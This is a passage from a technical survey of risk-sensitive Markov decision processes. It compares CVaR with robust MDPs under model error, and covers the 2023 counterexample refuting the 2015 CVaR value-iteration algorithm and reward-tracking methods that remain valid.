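The cautious policy's return on successful runs was about 4% lower. Discounting makes this loss look smaller than it is. If the average returns are discounted like the objective, they correspond to routes of roughly 46 and 56 moves, so the safer route was about a fifth longer.

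The difference in failures is far too large to be due to chance, even though the 400 runs shared only 20 maps. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because shifted obstacles lie outside the trajectory budget. If an obstacle moves into a cell that was free on the original map, a collision there has a nominal probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any budget is still zero. The CVaR policy succeeded because it kept its distance from obstacles to avoid slipping into them on the original map, and the same margin protected it when they moved by one cell. The margin would not have protected it from an unmapped obstacle in the middle of its longer route.

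A test that matched the theorem would have kept the map and changed the slip probabilities. The experiment also did not include a robust MDP for comparison, so it shows that a risk-averse policy does better than a risk-neutral one on these maps, but not whether a trajectory budget is better than a per-step cap. One reviewer called the grid a good first step and asked for a more complex domain.

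## Model errors that the 2015 equivalence does not cover

A CVaR agent and a robust agent disagree even on simple choices. They should make much the same choices if CVaR were a single framework for both bad luck and faulty models, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* proposes.

Option A returns 10 for certain in the nominal model, but in reality it may fail and return −20, with an unknown probability of up to 0.2. Option B returns 8 or 11 with equal chance, and the agent knows these odds. An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.5 on the nominal model scores A at 10 and B at 8, so it takes A. A robust agent assumes the highest failure probability, which gives A a score of $0.8\times10+0.2\times(-20)=4$ and B a score of 9.5, so it takes B.

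Now suppose option C returns 0 or 24 with equal, known probability, and option D always returns 10. The robust agent is certain of both models, so it compares their expected returns, 12 and 10, and chooses C. The CVaR of C at level 0.5 is 0, so the CVaR agent chooses D.

Changing the CVaR level does not make the two agents agree. A's CVaR is 10 at every level and B's CVaR never exceeds its mean of 9.5, so no CVaR agent chooses B. A CVaR agent chooses C only if $\alpha$ is above 6/7 (about 0.86), which is close to ignoring risk.

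### Outcomes the nominal model rules out

The CVaR agent misses the danger in A because its adversary can only multiply probabilities, and failure has a nominal probability of zero. Grand-Clément makes this restriction explicit by requiring every model in the ambiguity set to be absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal one, so it gives zero probability to whatever the nominal model rules out.

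Deterministic models are the extreme case. If a route planner treats all travel times as fixed, each plan leads to only one possible run. The adversary then has no other outcomes to reweight, so a plan's CVaR equals its predicted return at every level. The CVaR agent chooses the same plan as an agent that ignores risk, however inaccurate the travel time estimates are.

The designer could give every conceivable failure a small nominal probability, but in this example no single CVaR level would then reproduce both of the robust agent's choices. Suppose A fails with nominal probability 0.01. At level 0.5 the adversary can only double this, so A scores 9.4 and still beats B. At level 0.05 the adversary can raise it to 0.2, and A scores 4, as in the robust calculation. The CVaR agent now prefers B at any level below 0.15, but it still chooses C only at levels above 0.86.

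Other ways of measuring the distance between models do allow new outcomes. Many ambiguity sets use a $\varphi$-divergence, which compares a changed distribution $p$ with the nominal $\bar p$ by

$$\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}\right)$$

for some convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$. The ratio is undefined for an outcome that the nominal model rules out. By the convention given in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025), such an outcome contributes $p(s')$ times the limit of $\varphi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\varphi(t)=t\log t$ and the limit is infinite. CVaR's cap fits the same scheme, with a $\varphi$ that is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it. An infinite limit excludes every model with a new outcome, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein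 Distance* (2016) points out. Total variation, which measures how much probability has to move, uses $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$. Its limit is one half, so new outcomes have a finite cost.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far probability moves. It is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that, under the nominal model, a robot is certain to arrive in a particular grid cell. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 cells around that model contains models in which the robot lands one cell away with probability 0.1, or five cells away with probability 0.02. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) observes that a ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome, provided the distances are finite.

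By this measure, the shifted obstacles in the 2015 grid experiment were a small error. Each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving by one cell, so the distribution of its position was 0.5 cells from the original map. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the original map was infinite.

The difference matters most for rare events. If a product fails in 1% of trials, there is a 60% chance that 50 trials will include no failures. A model estimated from the observed frequencies would then give failure zero probability, and a Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius around that model would exclude the true distribution.

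To use a set that allows new outcomes, someone must list the possible outcomes and, for a Wasserstein set, specify the distances between them. The radius matters too. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the estimated distribution, while a large enough ball allows any listed outcome to happen for certain. A suitable distance alone does not determine whether the agent chooses A or B. With a total variation radius of 0.2 around both options and −20 as the worst listed payoff, A scores 4 and B scores $0.5\times8+0.3\times11+0.2\times(-20)=3.3$. The agent takes A again because both options have the same radius, even though B's odds are known. For the robust objective to favor B, the radius must reflect what the agent knows about each option.

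Wasserstein sets can still be practical in sequential problems. Grand-Clément considers a model in which new transition probabilities are drawn every period from an unknown distribution. If that distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball specified separately for each state, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP that is rectangular by state.

### Errors that recur at every step

The trajectory budget limits the total change over a run, but a wrong entry in a table of transition probabilities is wrong on every visit. Suppose a robot slips independently at each step with nominal probability 0.1 but true probability 0.2, and each slip lowers the return by 1.

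| Steps | Expected return, nominal model | CVaR at level 0.05, nominal model | Expected return, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −3.3 | −2 |
| 100 | −10 | −16.6 | −20 |
| 1,000 | −100 | −120 | −200 |

Over 10 steps, CVaR is a lower bound on the true expected return. Over 100 steps it exceeds that return, and over 1,000 it hardly differs from the nominal mean. Independent random fluctuations partly cancel out, so the gap between the mean and CVaR grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the loss from a persistent model error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

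The formal guarantee fails even for a much smaller error if the task is long enough. If the true slip probability is 0.11, each slip is 1.1 times as likely as under the nominal model. The budget at $\alpha=0.05$ is 20. A run that slips at every step has a likelihood ratio of $1.1^{31}\approx19.2$ after 31 steps and $1.1^{32}\approx21.1$ after 32, so the 2015 result does not apply to tasks of 32 steps or more.

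Some protection remains even without the guarantee, since a robot is too unlikely to slip 32 times in a row for this to matter in practice. In a task of 100 steps, a run exceeds the budget only if it contains at least 39 slips, which has a probability below one in a hundred billion when the true slip probability is 0.11. At this slip probability, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by only about 0.00054 per step on average, so a typical run would take about 5,500 steps to reach the budget. If the true slip probability is 0.2, a typical run reaches the budget in fewer than 70 steps.

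Persistence also changes how uncertainty about the model affects returns. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish static transition probabilities, which are drawn once for the whole run, from resampled ones, which are drawn again at every step. In their example, a process stays in its starting state with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If this probability is redrawn at every step, the process behaves exactly as if it were known to be one half. The chance of still being in the starting state after ten steps is then 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 11 if the probability is drawn only once.

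Suppose each step in that state carries a penalty. An agent whose nominal model sets the probability of staying at one half would underestimate the chance of a ten-step delay by a factor of 93. That error exceeds a trajectory budget of 20, even though the nominal probability is correct on average.

In another respect, the CVaR adversary has too much freedom, because it can change the transition probabilities during a run, whereas a fixed model error stays the same. Grand-Clément illustrates the difference with two states and a reward of 1 for each step on which the state does not change. One candidate model always sends the process to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and mixtures of the two are allowed. An adversary that alternates between the two models holds the return at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum return is 10, and an adversary that must keep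 one mixture for the whole run cannot push the return below about 4.99.

If the model error is fixed, the agent can also learn about it from past transitions. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly bets on whether a two-state process will stay where it is or move, without knowing the fixed probability that governs the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past guarantees a return of −3.33. A policy that observes one early transition and then bets accordingly guarantees at least −2.66. An agent that plans against a new error at every step gives up this advantage.

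### Errors that states share

One mistake can also affect many states at once, as a wrong estimate of the pests' resistance does on the farm. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model such errors with a few uncertain factors. Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and every row of the transition table is a known mixture of the factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}^{i}\,w_i.$$

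The weights $u_{sa}^i$ are fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. In the simplest case, two states share a single factor, so their next-state probabilities must be identical.

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the idea on a machine that wears out through eight conditions and can be repaired in two ways. They scaled returns so that the nominal policy's expected return was 100, and allowed each uncertain probability to be off by up to 0.09. The nominal policy's worst-case return was 90.04 under the factor model and 85.46 under a set that was rectangular by state. The robust policy for the rectangular set raised the worst-case return to 86.62 but reduced the nominal return to 97.81. Under the factor model, the robust policy was identical to the nominal one.

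Grand-Clément's later notes show that linking the states does not weaken the adversary in problems of this kind. When rewards do not depend on the next state, as with this machine, a factor-based set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set (by state and action) that contains it. This is because the adversary does most damage by making each factor favour next states with low values, and the same choice is worst in every state. The difference between 90.04 and 85.46 must therefore come from the size and shape of the two sets, which Goyal and Grand-Clement built with different limits on the total deviation.

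If rewards depend on the next state, the links between errors can restrict the adversary, but finding the worst-case return of a given policy is then NP-hard, even with a single factor. Factor models describe shared errors more faithfully than rectangular sets do, but so far they have either given the same answer as a rectangular set or made the problem much harder to solve.

The CVaR formula needs no list of factors because it allows any pattern of changes within the budget. It allows a shared error only if its combined effect on each run stays within that budget. For example, a mistake about resistance that multiplies the chance of crop failure by 1.5 every season exceeds a budget of 20 after eight failures.

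### More data

Unlike aleatoric variability, ambiguity shrinks as data accumulate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% confidence interval for an unknown probability extends about 0.136 on either side of the observed frequency after 100 trials, and about 0.0136 after 10,000. Confidence regions based on a $\varphi$-divergence also shrink. In *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, the radius is inversely proportional to the sample size.

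The robust agent's score for A can therefore change as data accumulate. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure probability may still be as high as 0.136, so A scores 5.9 and the agent stays with B. After 10,000 such trials, A scores 9.59, just above B's 9.5, and the agent switches. Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound for rare events, and an exact one-sided binomial bound would justify the switch after 179 trials without a failure. With either bound, the robust agent takes A only after the trials have shown it to be safe, whereas the CVaR agent took A from the beginning, before any trials.

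More data would not change the CVaR agent's valuation of C, because C's odds really are even and the worst half of its outcomes pays 0. This valuation is reasonable for someone who dislikes a large chance of getting nothing, but it has nothing to do with model error.

As with exponential utility, a designer guarding against a poor model should raise $\alpha$ towards 1 as the data improve, while one guarding against bad luck should keep it fixed. An agent that needs both kinds of caution has only one $\alpha$ to set, so it must end up either too cautious about the model or not cautious enough about luck.

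### What the adversary reweights

A robust MDP uses the same ambiguity set to evaluate every policy. The dual form of CVaR uses a set of changes to the evaluated policy's own distribution of runs, so the set depends on the policy.

The same transition can therefore appear more dangerous under one policy than under another. In the earlier example where static CVaR was more conservative than nested CVaR, the adversary at level 0.5 raised the probability of a loss of 10 in one state from its nominal value of 0.2 to 1. If another policy goes straight to that state, the adversary at the same level can raise the probability only to 0.4. Yet the true probability of the loss in that state is the same for both policies, and so is any error in the estimate of 0.2.

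The adversary also reweights randomness unrelated to the dynamics. If rewards are noisy, it makes low rewards more likely, even when the designer knows the noise distribution exactly. For example, C's payoff might come from a fair coin that the agent has inspected, but CVaR at level 0.5 would still evaluate C as if the coin always landed on the losing side.

The adversary can bias the agent's own random choices too, which removes a standard defence against ambiguity. In the earlier urn, where the proportion of red balls lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back, and the true proportion is $p$, its expected payoff is

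$$\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

for every possible $p$. The coin removes the ambiguity completely, and the robust agent values the randomised bet at 0.5. At level 0.75, CVaR scores all three bets at 1/3, because each has an even chance of paying 1 under the nominal model.

### When CVaR does bound the return in a wrong model

A defender of the 2015 result can reply that every robust method fails when the truth lies outside its ambiguity set, and that CVaR does protect against errors inside its own. This is correct, and the conditions can be made precise. Suppose that

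- the true model allows no outcome that the nominal model rules out,
- no true transition probability is more than $\kappa$ times its nominal value,
- a run passes through misestimated transitions at most $m$ times.

Then no run is more than $\kappa^m$ times as likely as the nominal model predicts. Write $\mathbb{E}_*$ for the expectation under the true model. For any deterministic policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_*[G]\;\ge\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\qquad\text{whenever }\alpha\le\kappa^{-m},$$

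with CVaR computed in the nominal model. The designer should choose $\alpha=\kappa^{-m}$, because a smaller value only loosens the bound. If probabilities may be too low by a factor of 1.5 on at most three steps, for example, $\alpha$ should be about 0.30.

A designer can estimate $\kappa$ from data. If an outcome has an estimated probability $\hat p$ and the confidence interval extends $h$ above it, the ratio is at most $1+h/\hat p$. For example, if the rarest outcome that matters has $\hat p=0.05$ and three steps are doubtful, Hoeffding's half-width gives a ratio of 3.7 and $\alpha\approx0.02$ after 100 samples of each doubtful transition. After 10,000 samples of each, the ratio is 1.27 and $\alpha\approx0.49$. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so a designer who wants all of them to hold at once needs wider intervals and a smaller $\alpha$.

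A weaker bound survives when some runs break the cap. Let $\delta$ be the true probability of all runs whose likelihood ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$, including runs that are impossible in the nominal model. Let $z$ be the value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ under the nominal model, and let $G_{\min}$ be the lowest possible return. As in the proof of the dual form, the true expected return is at least $z$ minus the true average shortfall below $z$. Runs within the cap contribute at most $1/\alpha$ times the nominal average shortfall. The other runs have total probability $\delta$, and none of them can fall short of $z$ by more than $z-G_{\min}$. Therefore

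$$\mathbb{E}_*[G]\;\ge\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)-\delta\,(z-G_{\min}).$$

If the robot's true slip probability is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the correction over 100 steps is negligible, and CVaR at level 0.05 is still a valid bound in practice. If the true slip probability is 0.2, about 64% of runs exceed the cap and the bound is useless. For option A with a failure probability of 0.2, the formula gives $10-0.2\times30=4$, the exact expected payoff, but the designer has to supply the 0.2 and the failure payoff of −20 from outside the nominal model. An agent that maximises CVaR takes A because it ignores the correction.

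*Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) gives a more general result about small errors. It studies nested risk measures when the transition probabilities, costs and risk preferences depend on a parameter that may be slightly wrong. Such errors can come from estimating the model, from asking people about their attitudes to risk, or from equipment that degrades over time. Under suitable continuity conditions, a small change in the parameter changes the optimal value only slightly, and under stronger conditions the paper gives an explicit bound on the change. These results extend earlier ones for agents that ignore risk, so this stability is not a benefit of risk aversion. It also gives no guarantee against the worst model in a set.

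CVaR's guarantee requires the agent to be cautious even where the odds are known. With an estimated probability of 0.05 and three doubtful steps, the rule requires a level of 0.49 even after 10,000 samples, and at that level the agent still chooses a certain 10 over C. The rule permits a level above 6/7 only after about 265,000 samples. The robust agent takes C from the start because it applies its caution only to the doubtful probabilities.

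## Computing CVaR-optimal policies: the 2015 algorithm and its refutation in 2023

The trajectory budget turns the CVaR of a given policy into a worst-case expected return. Finding the policy with the highest CVaR is harder, because the best action in a state can depend on what has already happened in the run. This can be handled by adding a number to the state that summarizes the past. The 2015 algorithm adds the running risk level, but it can return a suboptimal policy. An older method correctly finds the optimal policy by adding the reward collected so far.

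### The risk level as part of the state

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler worked out how to compute a policy's CVaR one step at a time. Suppose the running risk level is $y$ and the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The adversary chooses next-state probabilities $q(s')$, which gives the step a likelihood ratio of $\ell(s')=q(s')/\bar P(s'\mid s,a)$. If $G$ is the return from this step onward, then

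$$\mathrm{CVaR}_y(G)=\min_q\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y\ell(s')}(G\mid s'):\;\ell(s')\le\frac1y\ \text{for every }s'\Bigr\}.$$

Today's CVaR is a weighted average of tomorrow's CVaRs, each at its own level.

Chow and colleagues built a value iteration on this formula by letting the agent pick the best action for every combination of state and level:

$$V(s,y)=\max_a\min_q\sum_{s'}q(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',y\ell(s'))\bigr).$$

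They stated that repeating this calculation gives the highest possible CVaR and that the maximising actions form an optimal policy. To follow the policy, the agent updates its risk level after each transition, using the ratio the adversary would have chosen.

A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a modest grid covers it, whereas the reward collected so far can range widely. Chow and colleagues interpolated $yV(s,y)$ between grid points, which turned the adversary's problem into a linear program, and they proved an error bound that goes to zero as the grid becomes finer. One run of the algorithm also seemed to give the optimal policy for every $\alpha$ and every starting state. A run took about two hours on their map of 3,312 states.

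### A counterexample with one decision

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted the claim of optimality with a small problem. The agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, acts once and receives a reward. It has a choice of action only in $s_1$.

| Starting state | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
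| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | −50 with probability 0.4, 100 with probability 0.6 |
| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | 0 |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | 10 |

Take $\alpha=0.5$. If the agent plans to use $a_2$ in $s_1$, the worst half of runs are those that start there, and the CVaR is 0. If it plans to use $a_1$, it gets −50 in 20% of runs, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5}(G)=\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10}{0.5}=-14.$$

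Randomizing between the actions does not help, because the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs. The best possible value is therefore 0.

Now apply the algorithm. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the adversary gives to $s_1$. The budget is 2 and the nominal probability is 0.5, so $\zeta$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the risk level in $s_1$ is $0.5\times\zeta/0.5=\zeta$. For each action in $s_1$, the decomposition gives the following expected return as a function of $\zeta$:

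$$\theta_1(\zeta)=\max\{10-60\zeta,\;90\zeta-50\},\qquad\theta_2(\zeta)=10-10\zeta.$$

The minimum of $\theta_1$ is −14, at $\zeta=0.4$, and the minimum of $\theta_2$ is 0, at $\zeta=1$. Both match the direct calculation. But the algorithm first takes the better action at each $\zeta$, then minimises over $\zeta$. The resulting curve follows $\theta_2$ up to $\zeta=0.6$ and $\theta_1$ after that, and its minimum is 4, at the point where the two cross.

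The algorithm thus reports a CVaR of 4, which no policy achieves. The two actions also tie at level 0.6, so it may return the policy that uses $a_1$ and has a true CVaR of −14. A finer grid does not help, since the calculation above used no grid at all. In this problem the reported value is too high at every level between 0.3 and 0.8:

| $\alpha$ | Best true CVaR | Value from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
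| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

### An adversary who has already committed

The agent's real problem is to choose a policy and then face the worst $\zeta$ for that policy. The algorithm reverses the order, and in general

$$\max_\pi\min_\zeta\theta_\pi(\zeta)\;\le\;\min_\zeta\max_\pi\theta_\pi(\zeta).$$

A player who moves second, knowing the other's choice, can do at least as well as by moving first. The two orders of play give the same value only if the problem has a saddle point, and this one does not. The mistake is in the 2015 paper's appendix, where one line of an induction moves the agent's optimisation outside the adversary's without justification.

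Suppose the agent plans to use $a_2$. The adversary's best reply is to start every run in $s_1$, which lowers the expected return to 0. The algorithm wrongly rules out this reply. With $\zeta=1$ the risk level in $s_1$ would be 1, where $a_1$ looks better because its mean is 40, so the algorithm evaluates the reply as if the agent would switch to $a_1$. If the agent plans to use $a_1$ instead, the adversary's best reply is $\zeta=0.4$, and the algorithm evaluates it as if the agent would switch to $a_2$. A real agent cannot make either switch. The adversary exists only in the calculation, so the agent learns nothing about $\zeta$ from reaching $s_1$.

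Hau and colleagues give a new proof that the decomposition computes the exact CVaR of any fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the hypothetical $\zeta$, including policies that use the whole history. They suspect earlier work missed the error because the method works for evaluation. The duality between CVaR and the trajectory budget also still holds, because it too concerns a fixed policy. In principle, an agent could evaluate every policy and keep the best, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

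The error had by then spread to other work. Hau and colleagues list several papers that reused or extended the algorithm, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles and *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, which extended the decomposition to unknown models without proof. Some authors had hinted that the exchange might fail, and Hau and colleagues thank Yinlam Chow, the first author of the 2015 paper, for comments that inspired their own. The failure counts in the 2015 grid experiment are still valid because they come from simulated runs, but it no longer follows that the policy labelled $\alpha=0.11$ had the highest CVaR at that level.

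### Problems in which the exchange is harmless

The Bellman equation of a rectangular robust MDP also lets the agent choose its later actions inside the adversary's minimum, but its result is correct because the adversary's options in $s_1$ don't depend on its earlier moves. Each action in $s_1$ therefore has a single worst-case value. With a cap of 2 at every step, $a_1$ is worth $(0.4\times(-50)+0.1\times100)/0.5=-20$ and $a_2$ is worth 0. The agent prefers $a_2$ for every $\zeta$, so it does not need to know $\zeta$. Under a trajectory budget, the adversary's first move changes how much it can do in $s_1$, and the best action changes as a result.

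Adding a continuous variable to the state does not by itself invalidate dynamic programming. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) adds a budget variable to the state of a constrained robust MDP, and the robust dynamic programming equations still hold for rectangular uncertainty sets.

Value-at-risk has a decomposition that works for optimisation as well as evaluation, even though it also uses risk levels. If the run starts in state $s$ with probability $p_s$, Hau and colleagues prove that

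$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G)=\sup_{y}\Bigl\{\min_s\mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}(G\mid s):\;\sum_s p_s\,y_s\le\alpha\Bigr\}.$$

Here $y_s$ is the share of runs from $s$ that may fall short of the target. The agent chooses how to divide the permitted shortfalls among the states. Since this choice and the choice of actions are both maximisations, their order does not matter.

In the counterexample at level 0.4, the agent may fall short in 40% of runs. If 40% of the runs from $s_1$ and none from $s_2$ fall short, that uses only half of this allowance. Under $a_1$, the other runs from $s_1$ then return at least 100 and those from $s_2$ return 10, so the value-at-risk is 10. Under $a_2$ it would be 0. The agent therefore picks $a_1$, although a fifth of all runs then end at −50, because value-at-risk ignores how large the shortfalls are.

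Unlike the CVaR decomposition, a decomposition of entropic value-at-risk published in 2022 gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. The cap on total divergence lets the adversary divide its remaining allowance among the next states in any way that keeps the expected total within the cap. The 2022 formula fixes this division in advance by subtracting the logarithm of each state's likelihood ratio from $\log(1/\alpha)$. This makes the adversary too weak, so the formula can overstate the value but never understate it. Hau and colleagues derive the correct formula for a fixed policy, but it fails for optimisation for the same reason as the CVaR decomposition.

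### Contradictory demands on the risk level

Godbout and Durand looked for the cause of the failure in how the recursion evaluates policies whose actions depend on the risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the value that the recursion assigns to such a policy minus the true CVaR of the resulting behaviour. They prove that this gap is never negative, so any error in the recursion's value is an overestimate.

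To find out when the gap is zero, take the worst case for the policy's actual behaviour, as a set of likelihood ratios for whole runs, and try to assign a risk level to every history. The assignment has to satisfy these constraints:

- The level starts at $\alpha$ and ends each run at $\alpha$ times the likelihood ratio of that run.
- At every step, the average of the next levels under the nominal probabilities equals the current level.
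- At the assigned levels, the policy prescribes the actions that the agent actually takes.

The gap is zero exactly when some worst case allows an assignment that satisfies all the constraints. If a policy does not depend on the risk level, the last constraint holds automatically, which proves again that the decomposition evaluates such policies correctly.

In the counterexample at $\alpha=0.5$, suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of $a_2$. Its policy then takes $a_2$ in $s_1$ at levels up to 0.6 and $a_1$ at higher levels. The agent arrives in $s_1$ at level 0.6, so it takes $a_2$. In the worst case for this behaviour, every run starts in $s_1$, which doubles the probability of that state and requires a level of 1. But the policy takes $a_1$ at level 1, so no assignment of levels can match this worst case and also have the agent take $a_2$, and the gap is 4.

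Godbout and Durand prove that in some problems no single policy based on state and risk level is optimal for every $\alpha$, so a better algorithm could not find one. The two-action example shows the conflict. At $\alpha=0.4$ the best action is $a_2$, and the worst 40% of runs all start in $s_1$. They make up four fifths of the runs from that state, so the risk level there is 0.8. At $\alpha=0.9$ the best action is $a_1$. The worst 90% of runs include every run from $s_2$ and four fifths of those from $s_1$, so the risk level in $s_1$ is again 0.8. A policy optimal at both values of $\alpha$ would have to take both actions in the same augmented state.

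Godbout and Durand's own example adds a third action. The best choice in $s_1$ is $a_2$ for $\alpha$ below 0.375, $a_3$ between 0.375 and 0.6875, and $a_1$ above that. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in $s_1$, but the optimal actions there are $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_1$ respectively. A single policy therefore cannot be optimal for every risk level, whatever algorithm computes it. Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level they care about.

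### Histories that the adversary rules out

Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues had already noticed another peculiarity of the 2015 policy in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021). When the adversary gives a next state zero probability, the risk level there becomes 0. The cap $1/y$ is then infinite, so in the calculation the adversary can force the worst possible outcome at every later step. The agent can still reach such a state in reality, and it then plans only for the worst case.

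These are the histories in which the run has gone well. In the paper's example, with $\alpha=0.1$, the agent reaches a bad state with probability 0.1 and loses 10. The adversary makes that state certain, so the CVaR is −10. The other 90% of runs pass through a state that the adversary has ruled out, where the agent has three options. One would lower the CVaR because it risks a loss of 20. The other two keep the CVaR at −10 because their losses never exceed 10. The 2015 method picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss, although the other has a better average.

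Rigter and colleagues therefore let the agent change policy once it reaches such a history. From then on, it maximises the expected return among actions that still guarantee a total no lower than the value-at-risk. Returns at or above that threshold don't affect the average below it, so the change cannot lower the CVaR. They tested this on an inventory problem with ten rounds of purchases and uncertain demand, running each policy 20,000 times. The results for $\alpha=0.02$, converted from costs to profits, were:

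| Policy | Mean profit | Mean profit in the worst 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 164.4 | −16.4 |
| 2015 method | 113.8 | 13.5 |
| 2015 method with the change of policy | 149.6 | 13.1 |

The change recovered about 70% of the average profit that the 2015 method had given up, and the small difference in the tail is within sampling error. The gain was much smaller on simulated car journeys across Los Angeles at $\alpha=0.2$, where the average trip fell from 134.1 to 132.8 minutes. Rigter and colleagues computed the initial policies with the 2015 value iteration, so its refutation also removes the basis for claiming that these policies reach the best possible CVaR. The argument for changing policy does not depend on that claim.

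### Tracking the reward instead

The method that survives is older than the one that failed. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (another name for CVaR), started from the target-and-shortfall formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Writing $b$ for the target and maximising over policies gives

$$\max_\pi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_b\Bigl\{b-\frac1\alpha\min_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi\bigl[(b-G)^+\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

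The target and the policy are both the agent's to choose, so this exchange needs no saddle point. For a fixed target, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP whose state also records how much of the target remains. Let $w_t(s,b)$ be the smallest expected shortfall from step $t$ onward when $b$ remains. With $T$ steps and no discounting,

$$w_T(s,b)=b^+,\qquad w_t(s,b)=\min_a\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_{t+1}(s',\,b-r)\bigr].$$

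With discounting, the remaining target becomes $(b-r)/\gamma$ and the right side gains a factor of $\gamma$. The best policy needs only the state, the step and the remaining target. Unlike the risk level, the remaining target depends on rewards the agent has received, so the agent can track it without modeling an adversary.

In the counterexample at $\alpha=0.5$, for targets $b$ between 0 and 10, $a_2$ gives the smallest expected shortfall in $s_1$, which is $b$. The other state has no shortfall at these targets. The score is therefore $b-2\times0.5\,b=0$, and no other target scores higher. The method finds the right value and action. By the duality, it also solves the robust problem that motivated the 2015 algorithm.

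The risk level $\alpha$ does not appear in the recursion for $w_t$, so a single backward calculation over all targets works for every $\alpha$, and only the choice of the initial target has to be repeated for each one. Godbout and Durand describe reward tracking as limited to one risk level at a time, which is true of a policy with a fixed initial target but not of the table of shortfalls used to compute it.

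Bäuerle and Ott used one such table for twelve levels of $\alpha$ in a casino game. The gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, betting any amount up to the current capital and winning each round with probability 0.8. At $\alpha=0.025$ the best policy is never to bet. At $\alpha=0.877$ it is to bet everything every round, which leaves the gambler with 160 units about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The policy for $\alpha=0.508$ averages 12.31 units of final capital in its worst 50.8% of runs, compared with 0 for always betting everything.

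Bäuerle and Ott call the computation quite hard in practice. Testing each target requires solving an MDP, and the score as a function of the target can have several peaks. In the counterexample at $\alpha=0.75$, the score has a peak of 3.33 at a target of 10, where the agent uses $a_2$, and another of 0 at a target of 100, where it uses $a_1$. A local search that starts from a high target would stop at the lower peak. However, the slope of the score is bounded, so a sufficiently fine search over all targets will find the best one.

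The remaining target is also a continuous variable, and storing it on a grid introduces an error. For returns scaled to between 0 and 1, *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) rounds rewards to multiples of $\eta$, which adds at most $H\eta/\alpha$ to the loss in CVaR over $H$ steps. With ten steps and $\alpha=0.05$, limiting this bound to 0.01 requires a grid of 20,000 intervals for every state. The bound is a worst case, and problems with whole-number rewards need no rounding.

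The recursion also makes learning difficult because it gives an agent no feedback until the end of the run, when the shortfall becomes known. In problems without a final step, the equation also has a useless solution that is zero everywhere. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the only solution if a program stores only bounded values, as most learning programs do. The correct shortfall grows without limit as the target rises, so such a program cannot represent it.

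Their remedy is to measure how much the agent reduces the shortfall. Subtracting the expected shortfall from $b^+$ gives a value $u(s,b)$ that satisfies

$$u(s,b)=\max_a\Bigl\{b^+-(b-r)^++\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u\bigl(s',\tfrac{b-r}{\gamma}\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

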